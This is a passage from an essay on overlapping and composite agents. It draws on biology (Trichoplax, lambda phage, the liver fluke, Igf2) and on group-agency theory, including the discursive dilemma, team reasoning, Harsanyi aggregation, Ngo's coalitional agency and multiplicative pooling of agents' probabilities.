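d* = arg max_d E[u(o)], where w is drawn from ζ(d) and o from G(d, w)

Here w is the state of the world, o is the outcome, and G gives the probability of each outcome. The belief may depend on the decision. We can apply the same test to any group by treating its members' decisions as one joint decision and everyone else's as part of the world.

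For example, two people each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose to toss. Each may have had a reason. Tossing is the best option for someone who wants the two results to match but thinks the other person will somehow do the opposite of any definite choice she makes. But no utility function makes two tosses the only best choice for the pair. Two tosses make the four possible results equally likely, so the expected utility is the average of their utilities, and choosing the best result directly would be at least as good. The individuals therefore have intentions even though the pair doesn't.

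This model can handle overlap, because we can test the ward and the choir separately even though they share a nurse. However, it lets us attribute intentions too easily. If two strangers in different countries each put down a coin heads up, we can say that the pair wanted two heads, and the test is satisfied. The same problem arises when we say that a rock wants to be a rock. The model's author calls it extremely simplistic, and a fuller version would need to test what the pair would have done if circumstances had been different.

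The first requirement may also be too strict for biology. Newman and colleagues reviewed how agency changes when single cells give rise to multicellular bodies, and found that it depends less strictly on organisation in those bodies. A cell's agency seems to depend entirely on the closed organisation that maintains it, but multicellular bodies can gain new abilities in other ways. Cells that stick together become a new kind of material, which may flow, fold or form layers for physical reasons. Development can also strengthen abilities that single cells already had and divide them among different tissues.

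Their clearest example is *Trichoplax*, a tiny flat animal without organs. It glides on hair-like cilia that coordinate much as a flock of birds does, and it moves and catches prey with very fast contractions of its upper surface. So an account of agency that works for cells may not work for the bodies they make up, even if we describe both with the same mathematics.

Newman and colleagues reached this conclusion by weighing many kinds of evidence, and it depends partly on how they define agency. Their definition requires some behaviour that is unprogrammed and peculiar to the individual, while that of Barandiaran and colleagues does not. They also think that when a larger agent appears, it partly or completely suppresses the agency of its cells. Cells taken from an embryo can find their way through a maze to food, but in the embryo they never act independently. If so, even a perfectly nested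 body may not have active agents at every level at once.

### Agents that share parts

Viruses are a problem for nesting because they do almost nothing without a host's machinery, such as its ribosomes. When the virus lambda infects a bacterium, it may multiply immediately and burst the cell, or its DNA may join the bacterium's and lie dormant. Dormancy is more likely when several lambda viruses infect the same cell. If lambda is an agent, the ribosomes are among its working parts, but they are also parts of the bacterium. The virologist Patrick Forterre has proposed that the living form of a virus is the whole infected cell. This fits a cell that the virus has taken over completely, but it fits less well when the virus is dormant, because the bacterium goes on feeding and dividing as usual.

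Some parasites share a host's behaviour in a similar way. The lancet liver fluke spends part of its life in ants and has to get from there into a grazing animal. On cool evenings, an infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps her jaws onto it, where a sheep may eat her. If she survives until the day warms up, she lets go and returns to normal activity. The fluke is inside the ant, but for part of the day the ant's legs and jaws do something that benefits only the fluke. If we include those legs and jaws in the fluke's system, that system overlaps with the ant and, through her, with the colony.

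Richard Dawkins discussed parasites like this in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). A gene's phenotype is its effect on the organism that carries it, such as eye colour. Dawkins argued that we should also count effects outside the organism, including a beaver's dam and the behaviour of a parasite's host. On his view, an animal's behaviour tends to promote the genes responsible for it, even when those genes are in another organism. This explains why selection would favour flukes that make ants climb, but it doesn't show that a fluke is steering an ant on a particular evening. For that, we would want to know whether the ant would let go if we killed the fluke, and whether the fluke would adjust if climbing no longer got it into sheep. If only later generations adjusted, the test of Kenton and colleagues would identify the fluke's lineage as the agent.

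Conflict can also arise between genes in a single cell. Mice, like people, inherit one copy of most genes from each parent. The gene *Igf2* produces a growth factor, and in most tissues of a mouse embryo only the father's copy is active. A mouse that inherits a broken copy from its father grows to about 60% of normal size, while a broken copy from its mother makes little difference. Another gene, active mainly in the mother's copy, makes a receptor that removes the growth factor. The biologist David Haig explains this pattern by noting that a female may have offspring by several males, so a father's genes spread better if his offspring take more from the mother, at the expense of her other young.

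The two sets of genes sit in the same nucleus and work through the same cells, so no boundary around a part of the mouse could separate them. Calling them agents is probably only a heuristic, in Okasha's sense, since neither copy of *Igf2* senses the embryo's size and adjusts. But anyone who treats them as agents must accept that they share nearly all of their machinery. Conflict within a group also violates the conditions for treating a colony as a superorganism, and here that conflict occurs inside an ordinary organism.

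Partnerships between animals and microbes are looser. The Hawaiian bobtail squid has an organ full of glowing bacteria, whose light helps hide the squid's outline against the moonlit surface. It picks up the bacteria from seawater soon after hatching, and each morning it expels about 95% of them. The rest multiply during the day, and those it expelled may colonise other squid. Some biologists call a host together with its microbes a *holobiont*, but the squid's partner is a bacterial population that also lives in other squid and in the sea.

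In 2018, W. Ford Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen went further and proposed that a process can be a unit of natural selection even when the species that carry it out keep changing. In the nitrogen cycle, some microbes turn nitrogen gas into ammonia, others turn ammonia into nitrate, and others turn nitrate back into gas. Many species can perform each step. Doolittle and Inkpen compare such a process to a song, which lasts as long as it attracts singers. The process can continue even after all its original species have been replaced, and those species may take part in other processes too. Their proposal resembles the claim that one agent can be a pattern in many bodies. As with Janzen's dandelions, though, we would need separate evidence that the nitrogen cycle as a whole acts to bring about a goal.

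An agent normally needs goals, an understanding of its situation, and the ability to plan and act, but these can also come from separate systems, an arrangement called *decomposed agency*. The idea comes from work on AI, where a written goal may go to a program that makes plans for other systems to carry out. Similarly, when a doctor treats a patient in a coma according to his wishes, the goal is the patient's, but the doctor understands the situation, plans and acts. If the goal is the patient's, the treatment should change if he had left different instructions. A doctor with ten such patients is part of ten different arrangements, none of which contains all of her work.

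### A network in place of a tree

Nested agents form a tree, in which any two agents either have nothing in common or one contains the other. The simplest way to allow overlap is to replace the tree with a *partial order*. If A is part of B and B is part of C, then A is still part of C, and two different agents still can't each be part of the other. But one agent can be part of two others, neither of which is part of the other, as the nurse is part of the ward and the choir. The subagent relation in Cartesian frames already allows this for the teams of ants that share a member.

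A partial order lets us predict how changes spread. Suppose the choir moves its rehearsals to Thursdays. If the nurse is the only link between the choir and the ward, the ward's rota should change only if her shifts do. If she leaves the choir before the move, it should have no effect on the ward. If the rota changed anyway, we would know we had missed another connection.

The main drawback of a partial order is that it allows far too many candidates. With nesting, 30 people can form at most 59 agents, including the 30 individuals, because n members can form at most 2n − 1 nested groups. Without nesting, there are more than a billion possible groups. We can't determine from the order which of them are agents, so we still need a test, such as moving the food and watching the ants' traffic.

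"Part of" is also too simple a relation for several of the cases. The patient supplies the doctor's goal without being part of her. The squid and its bacteria influence each other, and a partial order can't represent influence in both directions. The nitrogen cycle's members change over time. For these cases we need a network with different kinds of links, perhaps each with a date. Such a network can describe almost anything, so it rules out less than a tree would.

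### Separate descriptions for separate purposes

We could instead keep several simple descriptions and use whichever suits the question. Levin is sympathetic to this approach. He judges a description by whether it improves prediction and control, and he expects more than one definition of an agent to be useful. For example, a doctor who regards tumour cells as irreparably broken will try to kill them, while one who regards them as cut off from a larger whole might try to reconnect them. Levin would decide between these descriptions by which treatment works.

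With this approach, we should expect the best description to change with the question. We can treat an infected ant as a member of her colony when predicting where she will be at noon, but we do better to treat her as part of the fluke's system when predicting where she will be on a cold night. Neither description has to include everything, which helps when complete networks are too large to draw.

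Separate descriptions become a problem when two of them apply at once. On a mild evening, we would expect the ant to be with her colony under the first description and on a blade of grass under the second. She can't be in both places, and we can't work out from either description the temperature at which her behaviour changes. For that, we need a third description that includes both the fluke and the ant's ordinary behaviour. The same problem arises with the nurse who has a shift and a rehearsal on the same evening. Separate descriptions therefore work best where the overlap has little effect, but we often want to understand the overlap itself.

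### Allowing only one agent

Integrated information theory avoids this problem by denying that overlapping agents can exist at the same scale or at different ones. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed it as a theory of consciousness, and Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, apply it to agents. The theory measures how much a system constrains its own past and future states as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. For a group of elements in state x, the calculation is

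φ(x) = min over past and future of [max over Z of (min over ψ of D(π(Z | x), ψ(π(Z | x))))]

Here Z is a set of elements in the system, and π(Z | x) gives the probabilities of Z's past or next states, given x. A cut ψ divides these probabilities into two independent parts, and D measures how much the cut changes them. For the past and the future separately, we find the cut that changes the probabilities least for each Z, then choose the Z for which this smallest change is largest. We then take the smaller of the two results. A related quantity, Φ, measures how much the whole system's constraints on itself depend on its being undivided. By the *exclusion rule*, if several candidates overlap, only the one with the highest Φ counts.

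The imaginary ant and scent mark that exchange branches at every step show why this is attractive. The ant's present branch has no effect on her next one, so alone she has a Φ of zero. Together, the ant and the mark have a positive Φ, because each determines where the other goes next and any cut would break one of these links. If we add the coin beside the path, Φ falls back to zero, because we can separate the coin from the rest without losing anything. The theory therefore draws the boundary around the ant and the mark, whereas the information measure A* kept rising as we added coins. The theory also relies on interventions, so its result doesn't depend on whether the ant and the mark start on the same branch.

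Albantakis and colleagues also use the rule to choose between levels. They simulated a creature that moves left or right to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others, and it responds correctly to 97.7% of them. Its network can be described coarsely, as two sensors, three hidden elements and two motors, or finely, as 72 logic gates. Φ was higher in the coarse description, so the theory selects that one, even though the gates determine everything the creature does. Levin's approach doesn't make this clear prediction, because he would allow agents at both levels, and he explicitly contrasts his view with integrated information theory on this point.

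The creature's sensors receive nothing from its hidden elements, and its motors send nothing back to them. To fall inside the boundary, a part has to affect the rest of the system and be affected by it, so the sensors and motors are excluded. The three hidden elements that remain can neither see a block nor move towards one. This boundary may be acceptable for a theory of where experience is, but it is a strange one for an agent.

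The rule is also very hard to apply because the 72 gates have about 4.7 × 10²¹ subsets, even before counting the ways to group gates into larger elements. Albantakis and colleagues could compare two levels because they had built the network so that the gates formed the larger elements.

More oddly, exclusion can make whether the ward counts depend on changes in the choir. Suppose the ward has a Φ of 5, the choir has a Φ of 4, and no other candidate that overlaps with them scores higher. Only the ward then counts. If the choir's members start to coordinate better and its Φ rises to 6, the choir counts and the ward doesn't, although nothing on the ward has changed. In practice, the nurse's brain probably has a higher Φ than either group, which would rule out both. A rock ant colony would also be ruled out if any of its ants had a higher Φ than the colony, however well the colony chose its nests.

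A nurse can work for a ward and sing in a choir, and excluding either group in advance only makes it harder to predict what each will do when she swaps her shift. A theory of consciousness may have good reason to allow only one candidate, since it seems that one experience can't belong to two subjects, but we have no similar reason to exclude one of two groups that share a member.

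## Goals and values held across individuals

A hospital ward may have goals, but it isn't obvious what it means for a goal to belong to a whole ward. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), the philosopher Christian List distinguishes three things that a statement like "the ward wants fewer infections" could mean.

A statement about a group's values could summarise what its members want, for example that most of a hospital's staff want fewer infections. We can call this a *combined* value. It depends on the rule used to combine what individuals want, and those individuals need not have anything to do with one another. Pollsters, for example, combine the opinions of teenagers who have never met.

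It could instead describe a *shared* value, meaning one that every member holds, believes that the others hold, believes that the others believe the others hold, and so on.

Or the ward itself could be an agent, with beliefs, goals and an ability to act on them, and one of its goals could be to have fewer infections. The staff may share this goal, but the ward could have it even if none of them do.

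Individuals can agree on a goal or value without sharing it. List gives the example of two generals on opposite hills who will win if they attack together but lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a plan, but he can't be sure that it arrived until he gets a reply, and the second general can't be sure that his reply arrived. However many messages get through, neither can be sure of everything the other believes about the plan, so neither attacks, although both want to.

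People can also believe that others in their group value something when none of them does. Prentice and Miller reported in 1993 that American students thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they were themselves. If everyone drinks because everyone else seems to like it, the custom can last even though nobody values it. We shouldn't conclude that the group itself values it, because the custom might end if a few students publicly admitted their discomfort, and we would expect a group that wanted to keep it to resist.

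### The discursive dilemma

A group can hold a view that few or none of its members hold because of the way votes combine. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q), and not otherwise. Three judges vote:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
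| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the *discursive dilemma*, each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts premise p, accepts premise q and rejects the conclusion "p and q". The defendant is liable if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

A group's majority views can even commit it to a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They agree to give it up if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so a two-to-one majority accepts each premise. All three employees therefore oppose the sacrifice, even though their majority views on the premises require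 it.

List and Pettit prove that the problem doesn't come from majority voting in particular. Suppose that a group votes on p, q, "p and q" and the denial of "p and q". No voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of votes in which each member is consistent, has a view on every question, and accepts whatever follows from her other views.
- It gives every member equal weight.
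- It treats every question alike, so the group's answer to a question depends only on the votes on that question, and in the same way each time.
- It always gives the group views that are as complete and consistent as each member's.

The proof for three members uses the judges' votes. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept the denial of "p and q". Since the rule treats members and questions alike, it must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group must accept "p and q", because it needs a view on that claim and has rejected its denial. But then it must also accept p, which it has rejected.

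For a larger odd number of members, we add pairs whose votes balance. One member of each pair accepts p, q and "p and q", and the other accepts only the denial of "p and q". For an even number, we can arrange the votes so that "p and q" and its denial have equal support. The rule would then have to accept both or neither.

A group can escape by giving up one of the conditions. It might let one person decide, but it would then lose what the others know. It might accept a claim only if more than (k − 1)/k of the members support it, where k is the number of questions, counting a claim and its denial as one. This guarantees that the group's views don't contradict one another. The court has three questions, so a claim needs more than two-thirds of the votes. No claim has that much support, so the court would decide nothing. Majority voting also gives consistent results for an odd number of members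 if their opinions line up from left to right, with supporters of each claim on one side and opponents on the other. The member in the middle is then always in the majority, and her views are consistent.

List and Pettit find it more promising to let the votes on some questions settle the others, as when the court votes only on the premises. But members may disagree about which claims are the premises. Someone who is sure that the company can't afford the guard might take that as a premise and conclude that the loss is unbearable.

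### Whether the judgement belongs to the group

In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgement on a claim generally can't be a function of its members' judgements on that same claim. This seems right, given their conditions. It implies that, to stay consistent, a group may need to hold a view that most of its members reject.

The judges' votes on p and q, together with the rule that premises come first, determine the verdict, so the example doesn't show that anything besides the members and their rules determines the court's view. The votes alone aren't enough, because another court whose judges held the same opinions could use a different rule and reach the opposite verdict. But an individualist can include rules in the explanation, since individuals follow them.

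According to the political theorist Lars Moen, defenders of group agency argue that if few or none of a group's members hold a judgement, the judgement must belong to the group, which therefore has considerable control over its own views. Moen rejects this inference.

One of his reasons is that members may not vote honestly. Suppose the court votes only on the premises, and judge 2 mainly wants to keep the defendant from being liable. She thinks the contract was valid, but if she votes against p, only judge 1 supports it, so the court rejects p and finds for the defendant. Judge 2 gets the verdict she wanted, and the court declares the contract invalid although two of its three judges think it was valid. Moen argues that treating groups as agents will not help us explain or predict such behaviour, and that we do better to look at what each member wants and how she expects the others to vote.

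The argument works well against the idea that a rule for correcting inconsistencies always gives a group a mind of its own. It is weaker as a general case against group agency, because it requires Judge 2 to have a good idea of how her colleagues will vote and to care more about the verdict than about saying truthfully whether there was a contract. Some judges and committee members surely fit this description, but we can't assume that all do.

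Better evidence for a group attitude would come from how the group uses its earlier judgements. List and Pettit consider a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose that most members oppose the cuts, but the party makes them only because of its earlier promises. We could still describe every step by describing the members, but we would have to describe them as treating the party's commitments as binding even when they disagree.

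The discursive dilemma therefore supports the claim that a group can hold judgements that most of its members do not. It gives less support to the same claim about values. The company in the example could acquire the goal of buying the guard, which none of its owners wants, but it would derive that goal from judgements that most of them accept.

### Asking what we should do

Members can also change what a group does by reasoning as members of it. Two players each choose Hi or Lo without communicating, and both know the payoffs:

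| | Other player chooses Hi | Other player chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player chooses Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost everyone sees that both players should choose Hi, but this is surprisingly hard to derive from the standard theory of rational choice. A player should choose Hi if she expects the other to choose Hi, and Lo if she expects Lo. If x is the probability that the other player chooses Hi, then Hi is worth 2x and Lo is worth 1 − x, so Hi is better only if x is more than 1/3. To estimate x, she has to predict the other player's choice, which depends on what the other player expects her to do. The outcomes where both choose Hi and where both choose Lo are each an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only her own choice, so best-reply reasoning doesn't rule out either one.

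Caring about the other player doesn't help, because if each player wants to maximise the total, the payoffs become 4, 2 and 0, and the game keeps the same structure.

Susan Hurley, Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people can use *team reasoning*, in which a player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what she will do?" Of the four possible pairs of choices, both choosing Hi is clearly the best, so the player does her part by choosing Hi. Team reasoning changes the *unit of agency*, the individual or group whose options and goals the reasoning is about, without changing anyone's payoffs.

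The three disagree about when people should reason in this way. Hurley argued that we shouldn't assume the individual is the right unit of agency. Bacharach regarded the question as psychological, since people who identify with a group tend to see a problem as "ours". Sugden thought a member has reason to do her part only if she has some assurance that the others are reasoning the same way.

The need for assurance matters most when it is costly to cooperate alone. Suppose that two people get 4 each if both cooperate and 3 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 5. Let ω be the probability that each of them reasons as a member of the team, and suppose that anyone who doesn't will refuse to cooperate. If team reasoners cooperate, the expected total is

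8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω²

If they don't, the total is 6. Cooperating is therefore better for the pair only if ω is more than 1/2. A person who wants what is best for the team may have to refuse to cooperate when too few people think of themselves as members.

### Evidence for team reasoning

Watching people choose Hi can't alone confirm team reasoning, because several other theories predict the same choice. A player might assume that the other will choose at random, which makes Hi worth 1 on average and Lo 0.5. Theories in which people reason this way, or reason about others who do, are called *cognitive hierarchy* theories. A player might also choose as though the other would anticipate her choice and match it, which makes Hi worth 2 and Lo worth 1. Or she might treat her own choice as evidence of what a similar person will do, as the copies in the prisoner's dilemma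 can.

In 2008, Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose studied games with a single equilibrium in which a different pair of choices would be better for the players as a group. Most people preferred the choice that suited the group, both in realistic stories and in abstract games. This is evidence against the view that people only look for their own best reply. But people might make the same choice if they reason as individuals and care about the other player's payoff, or if they expect others to be like themselves.

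In 2010 Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory with games in which players had to choose matching items. Suppose the items are three seaside resorts and an inland city. Someone free to pick any of them may prefer a resort and expect others to as well. But if the aim is to match a stranger, "choose the odd one out" is a better rule for the pair, because only the city fits it. One of their experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The researchers concluded that people reason differently in different contexts.

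Colman, Pulford and Lawrence reached a similar conclusion in 2014 after comparing three theories in games without an obvious best outcome. Each theory explained some of the choices, and most players considered more than one way of reasoning before choosing.

It therefore seems likely that some people sometimes ask what "we" should do. Some philosophers go further and say that such people have a special kind of "we-intention", or that they create a new subject which has the intention. List doubts that we need either idea, since ordinary attitudes can also explain coordination when everyone knows that everyone has them. In Hi-Lo, though, the players could have common knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's preferences and still not know which equilibrium to expect. A common belief that both will choose Hi would solve this problem, but we would then have to explain where the belief came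 from, and team reasoning offers an explanation.

Team reasoning doesn't require a value that belongs to the group alone. In the game Hi-Lo, each player already prefers the outcome where both choose Hi. Both players have this goal individually, and they share it as a team because of how they reason from it. If one player forgot she was part of a team, nothing else in the pair would sustain the team's goal.

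### Merging two agents into one

Theories of composite agents usually begin with members who each have a utility function. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how such members' values can combine. Suppose that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, using the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group prefers one option to another whenever all the members do, and is indifferent whenever all of them are. Then, apart from a constant, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

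U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Under the theorem's conditions, a group can't hold a value that none of its members hold. If no member cares whether the group treats its members equally, for example, the group can't care either.

Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI alignment, objects that merging in this way is too inflexible. Suppose that Alice and Bob merge into a single agent that has ten cakes to hand out, and each of them values every extra cake equally. If Alice gets a cakes, the merged agent's utility is

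w_A a + w_B (10 − a)

Alice gets every cake if w_A is larger, and Bob does if w_B is larger. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, so the smallest bribe could decide it. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser can never strictly prefer a toss to both of its possible results. Whoever lost the toss would also be tempted to back out.

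Critics reply that the problem comes from the example, because most people value a tenth cake less than a first. If Alice's utility is √a and Bob's is √(10 − a), equal weights give them five cakes each. If Alice does value every cake equally, a 50% chance of ten cakes is worth as much to her as five for certain, so she has no reason to object beforehand to a coin toss for all ten.

These replies seem correct about ideal bargainers who can foresee every decision and enforce every agreement. Ngo's stronger point is that real bargainers can't. To get a higher weight, Alice might say that going without cake makes her furious, and Bob may be unable to check. A married couple would be perfectly consistent if one partner made every decision and took full account of the other's wishes. But the other, having given up all power, would have to trust that partner to keep doing so. Most couples would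 rather divide the decisions and accept some inefficiency.

### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo proposes that a composite agent should instead be a coalition whose members keep some control, which he calls *coalitional agency*. The members agree on a procedure for making decisions, preferably one that is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. For example, two people can divide a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a piece. The person who cuts does best by making the pieces equal, and neither person has to report a utility function.

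He suggests a different procedure for each part of a decision. The coalition would form its beliefs with a prediction market, in which subagents bet on what will happen. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, which List describes, a bet on a candidate pays a dollar if the candidate wins. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% should pay up to 60 cents for it, so we can treat the price as the market's degree of belief. If a bet on the candidate costs 60 cents and a bet against costs 30, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting a dollar. Such trades push the two prices toward a total of one dollar. The market can therefore become consistent even if no trader tries to make it so, although bubbles can still distort its prices.

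The coalition would choose actions by auction. Subagents would bid for the right to carry out their plans, and the winner would receive whatever reward followed. A subagent that exaggerated the value of its plan would have to pay for the exaggeration, but it might still overbid occasionally to mislead its rivals.

Subagents need another procedure for values because no later event shows who was right. Ngo suggests that they vote. In one method, the random ballot, the coalition adopts each voter's favourite with a probability equal to that voter's share of the votes. A subagent with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of deciding the outcome and gains nothing by naming its second choice instead.

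Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this arrangement. We could then treat the coalition's market prices as its beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. As partial support, he cites Andrew Critch's work on agents with different beliefs, who do best by betting their influence on their disagreements. Agents who predict better then gain weight in joint decisions, whereas Harsanyi's weights stay fixed.

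Ngo describes the theory as vague and tentative, and the requirement of honesty may also restrict coalitions less than it appears to. Under the *revelation principle*, we can turn any procedure into an honest one by adding a step that collects everyone's true preferences and plays each person's best strategy for them. One critic concludes that we therefore learn almost nothing about a coalition from calling it incentive-compatible. That probably goes too far, since the principle still limits which results honest members can reach. But honesty alone can't distinguish a coalition from a crowd of people who each pursue their own ends.

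### When every part gains

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every member of a composite agent is better off for belonging to it. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, and treat the outcomes it makes likely as the ones it favours. Agent i's utility for outcome o is ln Pᵢ(o). The agents then combine by multiplying their probabilities:

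P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Summing the members' utilities with these weights, as in Harsanyi's sum, and converting the total back into probabilities gives the same formula. Member i gains if its average utility is higher under P than under its own Pᵢ.

Suppose that two friends are deciding how to spend an evening. Both give a concert 80%. One gives a film 19% and football 1%, and the other does the reverse. The friends have equal weights, so their scores are the same:

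| | Concert | First friend's second choice | Other friend's second choice | First friend's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend alone | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 |
| Multiplying | 90.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | −0.51 |
| Averaging | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |

Multiplying helps both friends, because each one's 1% lowers the other's second choice and leaves more room for the concert. Averaging helps neither, and Lee and colleagues prove that it can never make some members better off without making another worse off. They explain that averaging amounts to picking a member at random and letting her decide for everyone. The random ballot works the same way, so although it makes people vote honestly, it may be a poor way to keep every member in the coalition.

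Multiplying the members' probabilities also fails when there are only two outcomes. The combined probability lies between the members' own, so if there are two members, the one closer to certainty loses. With three or more outcomes, every member can gain, but some sets of agents are incompatible whatever weights we choose.

Under this measure of benefit, the first friend would score −0.22 if she went to the concert every time, which is better than she does with her friend. So part of what she gains from joining the pair is a sharper version of her own preference, which she could have had alone. The measure makes sense if an agent must act by sampling from its probabilities, but a person who prefers concerts is probably not worse off for always going to one.

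Lee and colleagues also prove that a composite agent can gain from joining a group while one of its subagents loses. For example, a person might do well in a hard-working team although the part of her that wants to sleep does badly. We would miss this conflict if we asked only whether the person benefited.

However, they also prove that we can split any agent into as many different subagents as we like. The mathematics therefore can't show that a particular split is real, just as a Cartesian frame can't show that a scent mark chooses where to point. Lee and colleagues' main application is language models. They prove that, under certain conditions, strengthening a friendly persona while keeping the model's overall behaviour nearly the same must also strengthen an opposed persona. But they similarly caution that "persona" is a heuristic name for a component of the probability model, which need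 not correspond to anything we could identify inside a trained system.

### Whether cooperation works alike at every scale

Ngo wants his theory to be *scale-free*, so that it describes the parts of a person, whole people, firms and countries in the same terms. Theories of hierarchical agency share this aim. One objection is that natural selection acts differently at these scales. The parts of an animal live or die together, so selection strongly favors cooperation among them, whereas separate people have partly different interests. Small communities in which everyone knows everyone can also do without the bureaucracy that larger ones need.

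A related objection is that selection and the amount of computation required might predict how far cooperation extends in most cases, but do not explain how millions of people, most of them strangers, can build a country that sends people to the moon. In the simpler cases, ants in a colony cooperate because selection acts on them together, and a firm can plan ten years ahead if no rival could bankrupt it sooner. To explain such a country, the objector thinks we would also need to explain why intelligent creatures extend their values far beyond the groups in which those values evolved.

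The theory of coalitional agency describes what a coalition does once it has working procedures, but it doesn't yet explain why people keep to those procedures when they lose. A supporter could rightly point out that markets and elections are how millions of strangers cooperate, but an election can't settle anything unless people accept its results.

### Values that run across a mind's parts

The theories of composite agents assume that every value starts out in some member or subagent. In *Ah Motiva 2*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen questions this assumption for a single human mind. The essay calls human values *diasystemic*, meaning that each one consists of aspects of many parts of a mind rather than being a separate part.

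A person notices a friend in a crowd more readily than she would notice an acquaintance. She has skills that work best when the friend is there, such as their way of cooking together, and memories that bring him to mind. These parts of the friendship help restore one another. If the two have drifted apart, seeing him across the street or taking up an activity they used to share may revive her affection. Benson-Tilsen asks how the friendship could survive if we deleted everything she knew about her friend. A brief feeling of warmth might remain, but nothing would draw her back into their old habits.

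The essay makes the bolder claim that a person's hands, or something else that does the same job, help to constitute her liking for blueberries. On this view, she can't value blueberries without being able to refer to them, and she learns what they are partly by picking them up. This seems too strong. Somebody who loses the use of her hands can go on liking blueberries, so the hands may have been necessary for acquiring the value without being part of it. The friendship is a better example because its parts continue to sustain it.

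Something can affect a whole mind without being diasystemic. Benson-Tilsen considers a mind that values making decisions by a parliamentary process, even about matters nobody has thought of yet. This value governs many parts of the mind but doesn't consist of them, just as a table supports many things without being made of them. By this standard, a coalition's voting procedure wouldn't be diasystemic either.

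Benson-Tilsen argues only about single minds, and is more confident that human values are like this now than that all values must be. But a group could have a value of the same kind. For example, a choir might sing in tune because the conductor stops when a chord is flat, warm-ups train the ear, older singers correct newer ones, and auditions favour people with good pitch. Most of the singers might still care more about each other's company than about tuning. The choir's value of singing in tune would then be neither a majority preference nor one that all the singers share.

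We could test whether the value of good tuning belonged to the choir by changing one part of the choir at a time. If a lenient conductor took over and the singers kept correcting one another until she became strict, the rest of the choir would have restored the missing strictness. If the tuning got worse and stayed worse, the value was probably the old conductor's. We would also need to rule out that a few determined singers wanted good tuning for themselves, perhaps by replacing them and seeing whether their successors took up the same habits.
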